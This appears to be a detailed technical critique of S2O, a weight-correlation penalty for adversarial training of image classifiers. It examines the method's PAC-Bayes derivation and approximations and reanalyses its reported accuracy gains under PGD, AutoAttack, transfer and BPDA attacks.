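Jin and colleagues consider independent noise too restrictive, because the weights of a trained network depend on one another. They allow the noise within a layer to be correlated, while keeping the same σ for every weight and no correlation between layers. The noise uₗ in layer l then has a correlation matrix

Rₗ = E(uₗuₗᵀ)/σ²,

with ones on the diagonal and the correlation between each pair of weights elsewhere. A layer with a million weights has a matrix with a million rows and a million columns.

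Correlation raises the KL divergence in the bound in two ways. First, it makes the cloud Q thinner, which adds −ln det Rₗ. (The exact Gaussian formula gives half that amount, but the omitted constants absorb the factor of two.) Second, correlated noise can move a layer's output further in one direction, because many small changes line up. The analyst must then use a smaller σ to satisfy the margin condition, which also raises the KL divergence.

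To measure this second effect, Jin and colleagues arrange the noise as a matrix Uₗ of the same shape as Wₗ, and define the column and row correlation matrices

Rₗᶜ = E(UₗᵀUₗ)/σ² and Rₗʳ = E(UₗUₗᵀ)/σ².

With probability at least one half, the spectral norm of Uₗ is at most cσ(‖Rₗᶜ‖₂^½ + ‖Rₗʳ‖₂^½), where c grows slowly with the depth and width of the network. The new bound is of the order of

√[(−Σ ln det Rₗ + (B + ε)² c² Φ S² + ln(nm/η)) / (γ² m)], with S = Σ(‖Rₗᶜ‖₂^½ + ‖Rₗʳ‖₂^½).

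With independent noise, every determinant is 1 and each square root in S is √h, so S² equals 4n²h. The bound then reduces to that of Xiao and colleagues, apart from constants.

The smallest example is a layer with two inputs and one output, which has two weights whose noise has correlation r. R has ones on the diagonal and r off it. Its determinant is 1 − r², its spectral norm is 1 + |r|, and its squared Frobenius norm is 2 + 2r².

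| Correlation r | det R | −ln det R | ‖R‖₂ | ‖R‖_F² | S² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 1.02 | 1.8 | 3.28 | 7.59 |
| 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 1.2 | 2.08 | 6.30 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5.83 |

In this layer, Rᶜ equals R, and Rʳ is the single number 2. Lowering the correlation from 0.8 to 0.2 almost removes the determinant term and reduces S² by 17%. The bound falls if the margins and the weight norms stay the same.

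Because methods such as TRADES train on both clean and adversarial images, Jin and colleagues use two correlation matrices, Rₓ for the clean images and Rₓ′ for the adversarial ones. They assume that the noise is a weighted sum, u = q·uₓ + (1 − q)·uₓ′, and that its correlation matrix is R = q·Rₓ + (1 − q)·Rₓ′, with an unknown q between 0 and 1. Strictly, both equations can hold only if uₓ and uₓ′ are identical or q is 0 or 1. Assuming Gaussian noise with correlation matrix R from the start avoids this problem.

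They then remove q by taking the worse of the two cases. If the clean correlation is 0.8 and the adversarial one 0.2, the eigenvalues of the two matrices range from 0.2 to 1.8, and their formula gives a lower limit of 0.36 for det R. An equal mixture of the two matrices has a correlation of 0.5 and a determinant of 0.75, well above the limit.

### Independent noise already gives the smallest bound

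The analyst chooses the noise in a PAC-Bayes bound. In 2022, Jin and colleagues noted that the inequality holds for any prior and posterior, and that the choice affects only how tight the bound is. The bound is therefore valid whether or not independent noise is realistic.

For fixed weights, independent noise makes both of the new terms as small as possible. The eigenvalues of R add up to the number of weights, so their product, the determinant, is largest when they all equal 1. Likewise, the largest eigenvalue of Rᶜ or Rʳ can't be smaller than the average eigenvalue, and independent noise makes all the eigenvalues equal. We can therefore get the tightest bound of this form for a trained network by setting R to the identity matrix, whatever correlations another method would estimate.

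The theorem shows that correlated noise makes this kind of bound worse, but it doesn't show that a network with correlated weights generalises worse. This is the most serious gap in the argument for S2O. Suppose two networks have the same weight norms, margins and training error, but estimated correlations of 0.8 and 0.2. The bound with correlated noise is lower for the second network. The bound with independent noise is valid for both networks, has the same value for both, and is tighter than the correlated-noise bound in each case.

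The derivation here bounds the effect of the noise using only its spectral norm, so correlating the noise brings no benefit. Correlation could help in another kind of bound, because a network may tolerate large changes to its weights in some directions and hardly any in others. Noise shaped to match those tolerances could be larger overall without changing the margins.

### A sum of squares instead of determinants

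Computing determinants and spectral norms of such large matrices at every training step would be far too slow, so Jin and colleagues replace all of these terms, for both clean and adversarial images, with the squared Frobenius norm ‖Rₗ‖_F², the sum of the squared entries.

The replacement makes sense because the squared Frobenius norm is the sum of the squared eigenvalues and the determinant is their product, while the sum of the eigenvalues is fixed. Bringing unequal eigenvalues closer to 1 tends to lower the norm, raise the determinant and lower the largest eigenvalue. With two weights, these three changes always occur together, as in the table.

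With more weights, the squared Frobenius norm can fall while −ln det R, the quantity it stands in for, rises. Jin and colleagues' proof that the two move together covers only matrices whose off-diagonal correlations are all equal, and it treats positive and negative correlations as separate cases. Switching between those cases can break the relationship, even with three weights. If every correlation is 0.5, the squared norm is 4.5 and the determinant is 0.5, so −ln det R is 0.69. If every correlation is −0.49, the squared norm is slightly lower, at 4.44, but the determinant is only 0.044, so −ln det R is 3.1.

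Equal negative correlations have to be tiny in a large matrix, so this example matters little for a wide layer. But real layers have unequal correlations, which the proof doesn't cover. Jin and colleagues tested these by drawing 10,000 random 9 by 9 correlation matrices and 10,000 random 16 by 16 ones, corresponding to layers with 9 and 16 weights, and found that the relationship held approximately. The last layer of an 18-layer network for CIFAR-10 has 5,120 weights (512 inputs for each of ten classes), and its correlation matrix may not resemble a random one. The stand-in is a sensible heuristic, and a much smaller concern than the choice of noise.

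### Estimating the noise from curvature

To penalise the correlation matrix, one has to have a particular matrix for a particular network. Jin and colleagues obtain it with the Laplace approximation, a standard method in Bayesian statistics. It treats the weights as uncertain and asks which values are plausible given the training images. Near the most plausible values θ*, it approximates the log-probability by a quadratic:

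ln p(θ) ≈ ln p(θ*) − ½(θ − θ*)ᵀH(θ − θ*).

H is the Hessian of the loss, the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the weights, averaged over the images. The linear term vanishes because the gradient is zero at a peak. This quadratic describes a Gaussian distribution whose covariance matrix is the inverse of H. A weight can vary more where the loss is flatter.

Suppose a layer has two weights and its Hessian has 5 on the diagonal and 4 elsewhere. The curvature is 9 when both weights rise equally and 1 when one rises as much as the other falls. The variances in these two directions are the reciprocals, 1/9 and 1, so most of the noise raises one weight and lowers the other. The inverse Hessian has 5/9 on the diagonal and −4/9 elsewhere, so the correlation between the weights is −0.8.

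S2O fits the theorem only loosely. The Laplace approximation requires a peak, where the gradient is zero, but S2O applies the penalty throughout training, when the weights are usually still far from one. The approximation also gives different weights different variances, while the theorem assumes the same σ for all of them. Converting covariances to correlations removes the variances from the penalty but does not make them equal.

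### Splitting the Hessian into two factors

The Hessian of one layer is still enormous. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its Hessian has a trillion entries and takes about four terabytes to store at four bytes per entry. Jin and colleagues reduce its size with a factorisation that Botev, Ritter and Barber developed.

Let a be the list of activations entering the layer, and let z = Wa be the layer's outputs before the non-linear function. Changing the weight from input j to output i by a small amount t changes zᵢ by t·aⱼ. For a single image, each second derivative with respect to two weights is therefore the product of two activations and a second derivative with respect to two outputs. In matrix form,

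H = (aaᵀ) ⊗ H_z,

where H_z holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to z. The symbol ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of the first matrix by the whole of the second. This formula is exact for one image and a fully connected layer.

Averaging over images introduces the approximation. The average of a product equals the product of the averages only if the two factors are uncorrelated, and the derivation assumes that they are independent:

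E[aaᵀ ⊗ H_z] ≈ E[aaᵀ] ⊗ E[H_z].

The assumption is doubtful for classifiers, because the loss curves less on images where the network is confident, and those images may also have larger activations. For example, a two-class network might have an activation whose square is 1 on an image where the correct class gets a probability of 0.5, and 9 on an image where it gets 0.99. The curvature is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 on the first image and about 0.01 on the second. Multiplying the squared activation by the curvature on each image and then averaging gives 0.17, whereas averaging each quantity first and then multiplying gives 0.65. Converting to correlations cancels any error that scales all the entries equally, so only uneven errors affect the penalty.

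In exchange, the million-row Hessian becomes two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices, which together take about eight megabytes. Inverting their Kronecker product also takes little computation, because the inverse of a Kronecker product is the Kronecker product of the inverses.

### Dropping one factor and most of the layers

After these steps, the layer's estimated correlation matrix is the Kronecker product of two smaller ones. One, called A, comes from the inverse of E[aaᵀ], and the other, which can be called C, comes from the inverse of E[H_z]. Jin and colleagues keep A and drop C. The squared Frobenius norm of a Kronecker product is the product of the two squared norms:

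‖R‖_F² = ‖A‖_F² · ‖C‖_F².

Lowering ‖A‖_F² lowers the product only if ‖C‖_F² doesn't rise enough to offset this. For example, if the factor for A falls from 3.28 to 2.08 while the factor for C rises from 2.08 to 3.50, the product rises from 6.8 to 7.3. C also changes during training, and S2O does nothing to prevent such an increase.

For efficiency, Jin and colleagues also apply the penalty only to the last layer, whereas the theorem sums over every layer. In an 18-layer network for CIFAR-10, the last layer contains fewer than one in 2,000 of the weights. The Kronecker formula suits this layer because it is fully connected, even in a convolutional network.

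In the last layer, however, the dropped factor doesn't exist, because E[H_z] has no inverse. Shifting all the logits equally leaves softmax unchanged, so the loss has no curvature in that direction. Adding weight decay to the loss would fix this by supplying some curvature. Dropping the factor avoids the problem, but leaves the formula for R that justifies the penalty undefined for the one layer where S2O uses it.

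The penalty describes noise in the last layer's weights but trains the weights of earlier layers, because A depends on the activations entering the last layer, which don't depend on that layer's own weights. Jin and colleagues made this explicit in 2022 by replacing a derivative with respect to the weights of layer l with one with respect to the weights of layer l − 1. In practice, S2O changes the features that the network computes from an image before it classifies them. This differs from methods that push the rows or columns of a weight matrix to be orthogonal, which act on the weights themselves.

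### What the penalty measures

Let M = E[aaᵀ] be the average, over a batch of images, of the products of pairs of activations. The penalty is the squared Frobenius norm of the matrix

Aᵢⱼ = (M⁻¹)ᵢⱼ / √((M⁻¹)ᵢᵢ (M⁻¹)ⱼⱼ).

M is the second-moment matrix of the activations. Jin and colleagues call it the covariance, but their formula doesn't subtract the average activations. The difference matters for ReLU units, whose activations are never negative.

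A batch of four images and two units shows this. The pairs of activations are (1, 1), (1, 3), (3, 1) and (3, 3).

1. The average squared activation of each unit is (1 + 1 + 9 + 9)/4 = 5.
2. The average product is (1 + 3 + 3 + 9)/4 = 4. M therefore has 5 on the diagonal and 4 elsewhere, like the Hessian in the earlier example.
3. M⁻¹ has 5/9 on the diagonal and −4/9 elsewhere.
4. Dividing by the diagonal gives A, with ones on the diagonal and −0.8 elsewhere.
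5. The penalty is 1 + 1 + 0.64 + 0.64 = 3.28.

Yet the two units are uncorrelated in the ordinary sense, since knowing that one is at 3 doesn't help predict whether the other is at 1 or 3. The penalty is large because both are active on every image. If each unit were instead independently active at a fixed level on a fifth of the images and zero on the rest, the off-diagonal entries would be −0.2 and the penalty 2.08. With two units, S2O therefore penalises overlap between activations, and the network can reduce the penalty by making units active less often.

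If the last layer's constants were treated as weights on an extra input that always equals 1, the entry between the two units in the example would become 0, and the entry between each unit and the extra input would be −0.67. Jin and colleagues leave the constants out of their formulas for convenience but note that one can include them this way.

Taking the inverse greatly changes the penalty in wide layers. With more than two units, an entry of A measures how much two units overlap after allowing for all the others. If 512 units all overlap equally, with a ratio of 0.8 between every pair, each off-diagonal entry of A is only about −0.002. The squared Frobenius norm of A is then 513, barely above its minimum of 512, so a penalty based on the inverse would barely penalise this overlap. Normalising M without inverting it gives the activations' own correlations, and the squared norm would be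 about 168,000.

The inverse also poses a practical problem. Jin and colleagues train with batches of 128 images, but a standard 18-layer network has 512 units before its last layer. Averaging over 128 images gives a matrix of rank at most 128, so M has no inverse unless the software adds something to it or pools many batches.

In an appendix to the 2022 paper, Jin and colleagues say they update the penalty with "a fast approximate method" that penalises pairs of highly correlated activations, and they refer readers to the code for details. This sounds closer to penalising the correlations between activations than to penalising the normalised inverse. The off-diagonal entries of the two matrices have the same size when there are two units, but the example with 512 units shows how much they can differ. Jin and colleagues add to the uncertainty in the code's instructions, where they tell users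 who combine S2O with TRADES and AWP on CIFAR-100 to change one pair of constants from 0.8 to 0.98 and another from 0.2 to 0.02, without saying what the constants do.

### The training loop

As the 2026 paper describes it, S2O on top of PGD training keeps the usual loop, with ten attack steps per image and, for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, a step size of 2/255. It changes only what follows the calculation of the adversarial loss J:

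1. Run both the clean and the adversarial images through the network, record the activations entering the last layer, and compute the matrices Aₓ and Aₓ′.
2. Move the weights a small step against the gradient of J + α(‖Aₓ‖_F² + ‖Aₓ′‖_F²).

The number α sets the penalty's strength. Jin and colleagues use 0.3 by default and 0.1 for plain PGD training on CIFAR-10. In the two-unit example, suppose J is 1.50 and the penalty is 3.28 on the clean images and 2.08 on the adversarial images. With α = 0.1, the total is 1.50 + 0.1 × (3.28 + 2.08) = 2.04. The 1s on the diagonals contribute 0.4 of this total, but they don't affect training because they never change.

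For TRADES or MART, J is that method's loss, and for AWP the step also includes the weight perturbation. Like AWP, S2O adds nothing to the trained network that could mask gradients. The extra computation lengthens each epoch by about a fifth.

### Whether the correlations fall

The approximations matter less if the penalty still reduces the correlations in the theorem. Jin and colleagues tested whether it does on an 18-layer network for CIFAR-10, using a subset of the weights. S2O lowered the spectral norms of the row and column matrices and raised the determinant of R, for both clean and adversarial images.

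Jin and colleagues estimated the correlations in two ways. The first, a Laplace estimate, is a weak check because S2O comes from the same formula and should be expected to improve it. The second used sampling. They trained the finished network for another 50 epochs with added noise and a very low learning rate of 0.0001, saved 50 sets of weights whose loss stayed within 0.05 of the original, and computed the correlations between the weights across those sets.

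The two estimates agree on the direction of the change, which supports the claim that S2O does more than reduce the value of its own penalty formula. But 50 samples can't fully describe thousands of weights. A correlation matrix estimated from them has a determinant of zero if it covers 50 or more weights, so a usable determinant has to come from a smaller group or a further approximation. The samples also come from a single training run, so neighbouring ones are probably similar. Both estimates also describe noise that the theorem doesn't require.

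### The choice of norm

Jin and colleagues prove their theorem for ℓ2 attacks but run most of their experiments with ℓ∞ attacks. Xiao and colleagues show that their bound also holds for other norms if one measures both B and ε in the new norm and multiplies their sum by a factor that depends on the number of inputs. For ℓ∞ attacks on a CIFAR image, which has 3,072 colour values, the factor is √3072, or about 55.4.

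This has little net effect, because B is much smaller in the new norm. When colour values run from 0 to 1, B is at most 1 in ℓ∞ and at most 55.4 in ℓ2. The product is 55.4 × 1.031 = 57.2 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and the sum is 55.9 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The same adjustment works for the bound with correlated noise, because the attack enters its complexity term in the same way.

The attack also has little effect in these formulas. With no attacker, the figure is 55.4, only 3% below the one for ℓ∞. Yet the generalisation gap in adversarial training on CIFAR-10 can reach 50 percentage points, far more than in ordinary training. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the larger gap probably comes from the weights. In their experiments with VGG networks, a family of convolutional networks, adversarial training led to a much larger spectral complexity Φ than ordinary training.

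If Φ is the cause, the bound supports limiting the layers' spectral norms more directly than reducing correlations. S2O has no term for Φ, and Jin and colleagues derive their advice by assuming that the other quantities stay constant, although those quantities may change. If the spectral norm of every layer in an 18-layer network rose by 5% and the margins stayed the same, the main term of the bound would grow by a factor of 2.4.

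### The size of the bound

Jin and colleagues never report a numerical value for their bound, and the constants they omit would make one hard to compute. Xiao and colleagues report that bounds of this kind exceed 10⁹ for VGG networks on CIFAR-10, and they name this as the main limitation of their work. A bound on an error rate is informative only below 1. Correlated noise can only increase the terms in the formula, so the S2O bound would be no smaller for the same networks, apart from differences in the constants.

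Reducing correlations couldn't close such a gap. In layers of 512 units, S is at most √512 (about 23) times as large with completely correlated noise as with independent noise, so removing all correlation would divide the main term by at most about 23.

A bound that is far too large can still rank networks correctly. Computing the bound for many networks and comparing it with their measured gaps could test this, but Jin and colleagues don't report such a test. They show that the estimated correlations fall and, separately, that clean and robust accuracy usually rise, so it remains unclear whether the lower correlations cause the improvement.

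## What S2O gained, and under which attacks

S2O raised both clean and robust accuracy in nearly all of Jin and colleagues' published tests. Across the eleven comparisons with results for both PGD-20 and AutoAttack, robust accuracy rose by an average of 1.4 percentage points under PGD-20 and 1.0 under AutoAttack, though AutoAttack accuracy fell in two of them.

### Networks, datasets and runs

Jin and colleagues first tested S2O in 2022, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. They mostly used an 18-layer network, ResNet-18, and a wide 34-layer one, WideResNet-34-10. They trained with ten-step PGD, allowing perturbations of up to 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 128/255 in ℓ2. They then tested the networks against FGSM, PGD, AutoAttack and CW-20, which takes 20 PGD steps but replaces cross-entropy with a loss that compares logits. They ran the main comparisons three times and left out the standard deviations because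 all were below 0.4 points.

Jin and colleagues report scores from the best epochs. According to their code page, these fall between epochs 100 and 110 when S2O is added to PGD training or TRADES, and between 100 and 200 when it is added to MART or to TRADES with AWP. They don't mention held-out images for choosing the epoch, so they probably used the test images. Rice and colleagues found that choosing the epoch this way inflates accuracy by only about 0.2 points.

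The ResNet-18 baseline also seems to come from near its peak. Its 52.77% accuracy under PGD-20 almost equals the 52.8% that Wu and colleagues reported for the best epoch of PGD training, so the comparison seems to avoid the mistake that exaggerated TRADES's lead.

Each cell shows accuracy in per cent without and then with S2O, for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255:

| Network and dataset | Base method | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
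|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | PGD training | 82.41 → 83.65 | 52.77 → 55.11 | 47.1 → 48.3 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 82.89 → 84.15 | 53.81 → 55.20 | 48.6 → 49.5 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | TRADES with AWP | 82.30 → 83.79 | 56.18 → 57.29 | 51.7 → 52.4 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | PGD training | 81.63 → 82.57 | 49.21 → 50.53 | 43.1 → 44.6 |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | PGD training | 81.97 → 82.48 | 50.76 → 52.93 | 44.9 → 45.7 |
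| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 83.98 → 85.67 | 56.82 → 58.34 | 52.7 → 54.1 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | TRADES with AWP | 84.99 → 86.01 | 59.67 → 61.12 | 56.2 → 55.9 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | MART | 83.51 → 83.91 | 58.31 → 59.29 | 51.2 → 54.1 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | AVMixup | 92.56 → 93.72 | 59.75 → 60.43 | 39.7 → 39.3 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 60.38 → 63.40 | 32.11 → 33.06 | 26.9 → 27.6 |
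| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | TRADES with AWP | 60.27 → 64.17 | 34.04 → 35.95 | 28.5 → 29.9 |

PGD-20 accuracy rises in every row, and AutoAttack accuracy rises in nine of the eleven. The average AutoAttack gain is 0.8 points without MART, whose 2.9-point gain raises the average noticeably.

The MART result is odd, because accuracy under PGD-100 and CW-20 rose by only about 0.8 points each. AWP had a similar effect in Wu and colleagues' experiments, raising MART's AutoAttack accuracy by 3.1 points and its PGD-20 accuracy by 2.1. Perhaps MART has a weakness that AutoAttack exposes and that either S2O or AWP partly repairs.

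The best AutoAttack score on CIFAR-10 in the table belongs to a network trained without S2O, the WideResNet with TRADES and AWP.

### The gain shrinks under better attacks

For TRADES on CIFAR-10, with and without AWP and on both ResNet-18 and WideResNet, Jin and colleagues report five attacks. Averaging the gain over these four comparisons gives:

| Attack | Average gain from S2O (points) |
|---|---|
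| FGSM | 1.2 |
| PGD-20 | 1.4 |
| PGD-100 | 1.0 |
| CW-20 | 0.7 |
| AutoAttack | 0.7 |

The gain at the bottom of the table is half the gain under PGD-20. Some of the gain disappears when PGD runs for longer. Going from 20 steps to 100 lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 0.3 points on the four networks without S2O, and by 0.5 to 0.8 points on the four with it. PGD-20 was therefore further from converging on the S2O networks, which made them look slightly more robust than they were. AVMixup had the same problem on a far larger scale. CW-20, which changes the loss, removes as much of the average gain as the full AutoAttack does.

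None of this suggests that S2O masks gradients the way rounding does. The discrepancies are small, and S2O improves accuracy under AutoAttack in most cases. But its benefit is one or two points, so PGD-20 is a poor basis for judging it, and the AutoAttack results deserve more weight.

### Clean accuracy rises more than robust accuracy

Clean accuracy improves in all eleven comparisons, by an average of 1.5 points. This is larger than the average gain under AutoAttack, and it affects how the robust figures should be interpreted.

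Subtracting AutoAttack accuracy from clean accuracy gives an estimate of Zhang and colleagues' boundary error, the share of images whose correct answer an attack can flip. The estimate is a lower limit, since a better attack might flip more. For PGD training on ResNet-18, it is 35.3% without S2O and 35.4% with it. Among the other ten comparisons, it rises with S2O in seven and falls in three. On CIFAR-100, it rises by more than two percentage points.

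In most of these tests, S2O helped the network classify more images correctly without making its correct answers harder to overturn. By contrast, adding AWP to TRADES lowered the boundary error by 1.7 to 3.7 points in all three settings that Jin and colleagues tried.

Extra clean accuracy is still useful, and some of it might be traded for robustness by training S2O with a higher TRADES weight β, which lowers clean accuracy and raises robust accuracy. Jin and colleagues kept β at 6 in these comparisons and report no test of S2O at a higher β, so it is hard to say whether S2O offers a better trade-off than TRADES alone would at another β.

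### Changing the strength of the penalty

Jin and colleagues varied the penalty's strength, α, for PGD training on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, and also measured PGD-20 accuracy on the training images:

| α | Clean | AutoAttack | PGD-20, test images | PGD-20, training images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no S2O) | 82.41% | 47.1% | 52.77% | 62.33% | 9.56 |
| 0.05 | 83.22% | 48.5% | 53.82% | 61.99% | 8.17 |
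| 0.1 | 83.65% | 48.3% | 55.11% | 61.50% | 6.39 |
| 0.2 | 83.43% | 47.8% | 54.59% | 60.27% | 5.68 |
| 0.3 | 82.89% | 46.5% | 54.24% | 59.36% | 5.12 |
| 0.4 | 82.54% | 46.7% | 52.92% | 58.41% | 5.49 |

The best α depends on the attack used for tuning. Accuracy is highest at 0.1 under PGD-20 and, by a small margin, at 0.05 under AutoAttack. At 0.3, the default Jin and colleagues use for other methods, accuracy is 1.5 points above the baseline under PGD-20 but 0.6 points below it under AutoAttack, so testing only with PGD-20 would make the default appear to work well here.

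The robust generalisation gap narrows, as the theory behind S2O predicts. Between α = 0 and α = 0.1 it falls by 3.2 points, with 2.3 from higher accuracy on test images and 0.8 from lower accuracy on training images. This result fits the theory best. Between α = 0.1 and α = 0.3 the gap falls by another 1.3 points, but only because accuracy drops on both sets of images and drops faster on the training images. Almost any strong penalty could narrow the gap that way, by keeping the network from fitting its training images.

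### Comparing the gains with chance variation

Two runs of the same training method give slightly different networks, so a small gain may be due to chance. Suppose each figure is the mean of three runs and the standard deviation is 0.4 points, the highest value consistent with Jin and colleagues' remark. The standard error of the difference between two such means is then about 0.33 points. With so few runs, a difference must reach roughly 0.9 points to pass the usual 95% test.

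By this standard, the PGD-20 gains are mostly secure, and only AVMixup's falls clearly short. The AutoAttack gains are less secure. Of the eleven changes, five pass clearly, one (TRADES on ResNet-18) is on the threshold, and five, including both losses, are too small to distinguish from chance.

The actual spread is probably smaller than 0.4 points. *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* (2023) lists spreads of 0.10 to 0.35 points for TRADES and MART on the same wide architecture. *Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2024) lists 0.04 to 0.15 points for MART and for a variant of TRADES with AWP. With a standard deviation of 0.15, the threshold would drop to about 0.35 points, and all nine AutoAttack gains and the loss for AVMixup would exceed it in size.

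Nine gains in eleven comparisons would be unlikely if S2O had no effect, though the comparisons share datasets and code and so are not fully independent. S2O probably improves accuracy under AutoAttack in most cases, typically by about a point, but the individual figures are too imprecise to show where it helps most.

### What the penalty costs

With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, S2O increased the time per epoch from 309 to 368 seconds (19%). Over 200 epochs, that adds a little over three hours to a run of about 17 hours. In ℓ2 training, the increase was closer to 25%.

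About half of the extra time comes from computing the penalty on clean images. When Jin and colleagues computed it from the adversarial images alone, an epoch took 340 seconds and PGD-20 accuracy fell only from 55.11% to 55.02%. Clean accuracy fell from 83.65% to 82.89%, which removes most of the improvement over the baseline's 82.41%. The clean-image part of the penalty seems to help mainly with clean images. Jin and colleagues give no AutoAttack figure for the faster version.

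AWP is a stronger competitor on training time. Wu and colleagues found that it added about 8% to training time and raised accuracy under PGD-20 by 2.6 points for PGD training on ResNet-18, compared with 2.3 for S2O. In Jin and colleagues' own TRADES comparisons, AWP alone raised AutoAttack accuracy by 3.1 points on ResNet-18, 3.5 on the WideResNet and 1.6 on CIFAR-100, while S2O alone raised it by 0.9, 1.4 and 0.7. These results favour AWP for someone who wants robustness and can add only one of the two, although S2O has the better record on clean accuracy.

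Adding S2O to a network that already uses AWP gained 0.7 points on ResNet-18 and 1.4 on CIFAR-100, but lost 0.3 on the WideResNet. Jin and colleagues changed constants in the code by hand for CIFAR-100, so some of the larger gain there may come from extra tuning.

### Transformers, fine-tuned networks and a third base method

The 2026 paper on S2O adds AutoAttack results for several other networks. Two of them are vision transformers, ViT-B and DeiT-S, which divide an image into patches and learn which patches to combine. Both were pretrained on ImageNet, then adversarially trained for 40 epochs on CIFAR-10 or on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

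| Network | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | Imagenette, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 48.33% → 48.97% | 64.20% → 66.40% |
| DeiT-S | 47.26% → 48.36% | 60.20% → 63.60% |

The Imagenette gains are much larger, at 2.2 and 3.4 points, but they may come from a test on 500 images, since every Imagenette figure in the paper, clean or robust, is a multiple of 0.2%. If so, the gains amount to 11 and 17 images, and each accuracy has a standard error of about two points. Testing both versions on the same images makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but the CIFAR-10 results are still the better guide to what S2O does for transformers. They resemble the results for convolutional networks.

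Jin and colleagues used S2O to fine-tune wide networks that other researchers had trained adversarially using a million synthetic images. After five epochs at a low learning rate, AutoAttack accuracy rose from 61.0% to 61.4% on CIFAR-10, from 31.0% to 31.2% on CIFAR-100, and from 31.3% to 31.6% on Tiny-ImageNet.

These gains are tiny, and the comparison includes only the original networks and the ones fine-tuned with S2O, with no control fine-tuned for the same five epochs without the penalty. Five extra epochs at a low learning rate could easily change accuracy by a few tenths of a point on their own. S2O did not damage these already strong networks, but the comparison is not enough to establish that it improved them.

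*Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Waseda and Echizen, 2024) proposed a method that keeps a network's internal features stable under attack. Combining this method with S2O produced larger gains. On a WideResNet, AutoAttack accuracy rose from 50.77% to 53.16% on CIFAR-10 and from 24.18% to 27.09% on CIFAR-100, while clean accuracy fell by less than half a point. This reverses the usual pattern for S2O and would be the best evidence for S2O if the result held up.

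Part of S2O's gain could be a reduction in overfitting that early stopping would also have provided. In the same comparison, plain PGD training reaches an AutoAttack accuracy of 46.26% on CIFAR-10, although Wu and colleagues got 52.60% from PGD training on a wide network with almost identical clean accuracy. The weaker baseline may have trained past its peak, and the network without S2O may have too. Jin and colleagues don't say whether they retrained the baselines or took the figures from earlier work.

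### Transfer attacks, and a warning sign on SVHN

Jin and colleagues also attacked the ResNet-18 networks with images made on a separate adversarially trained network. Under these PGD-20 images, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 62.63% without S2O to 63.87% with it. Clean accuracy was also 1.24 points higher with S2O, so the attack lowered both networks' accuracy by the same 19.78 points, and this test gives no evidence that S2O made the network harder to fool. On CIFAR-100, the attack lowered accuracy slightly less with S2O, by 19.9 points instead of 20.7.

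On SVHN, the transfer test undermines S2O's apparent gain in robustness. White-box PGD-20 left the baseline at 60.91% accuracy and the S2O network at 64.83%, a gain of 3.9 points. Images transferred from a different network left them at 63.76% and 64.31%. The white-box attack did more damage to the baseline, as is normal, but the transferred images did slightly more damage to the S2O network, even though the white-box attack had full access to its weights.

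A transfer attack that beats the white-box attack is a standard sign of a weak evaluation. The margin here is only half a point and might come from comparing different runs. Still, the two attacks should not be this close, and the most likely explanation is that PGD-20 missed many adversarial examples on the S2O network. If so, the apparent gain on SVHN is too high.

The 2022 paper's largest improvement was also on SVHN, where accuracy under an ℓ2 attack rose from 66.76% to 76.19%. The ℓ2 gain on CIFAR-10 was only 0.6 points, even though Jin and colleagues proved their theorem for that norm. They report no AutoAttack results for SVHN in either norm, so the 9.4-point gain is weak evidence of robustness until someone runs that test.

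### Why the BPDA test shows little

The 2026 paper also reports a test with BPDA, an attack that replaces a gradient-blocking step with a smooth function. After 20 iterations, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 75.62% with PGD training and 78.87% with S2O. On CIFAR-100, it was 51.37% and 54.01% respectively. Jin and colleagues take this as evidence that S2O improves robustness even against BPDA.

The baseline figure shows that the BPDA attack was not working properly. PGD-20 had already reduced the same baseline's accuracy to 52.77%, so at least 2,285 of the 10,000 test images withstood BPDA even though PGD had found adversarial examples for them. Even the images transferred from another network lowered accuracy more than BPDA did.

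BPDA should not be weaker than PGD here. Neither PGD training nor S2O adds a step that blocks the gradient, so BPDA has nothing to replace. If the attacker leaves the network unchanged, BPDA is ordinary PGD. With 20 iterations, the same budget and a sensible step size, it should then reduce the baseline's accuracy to about 53%. Jin and colleagues don't explain which part they replaced or with what. A poor substitute would point the attack in the wrong direction, and a very small step size would also weaken it.

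S2O's 3.25-point advantage on CIFAR-10 is larger than its advantage under PGD-20 or AutoAttack, but it was measured under a weak attack. An attack that fails adds no evidence beyond the PGD-20 results. AutoAttack is a better check for masked gradients because it includes the gradient-free Square Attack.

### No independent replication

Only S2O's inventors appear to have trained networks with it and published the results. Other researchers cite the inventors' scores. Waseda and Echizen, for example, list S2O at 54.10% under AutoAttack for a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 and mark the figure as copied from the original paper, although they reproduced TRADES and MART themselves.

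Mixing copied and reproduced figures can distort a comparison. Waseda and Echizen's own TRADES network reached 51.75%, about a point below Jin and colleagues' baseline. S2O therefore leads TRADES by 2.4 points in Waseda and Echizen's table, compared with 1.4 in the original experiment. Suzuki and colleagues, in *Adversarial Finetuning with Latent Representation Constraint to Mitigate Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2023), also combined scores from several sources, so their placing S2O among the four best methods for balancing clean and robust accuracy does not confirm the scores themselves.

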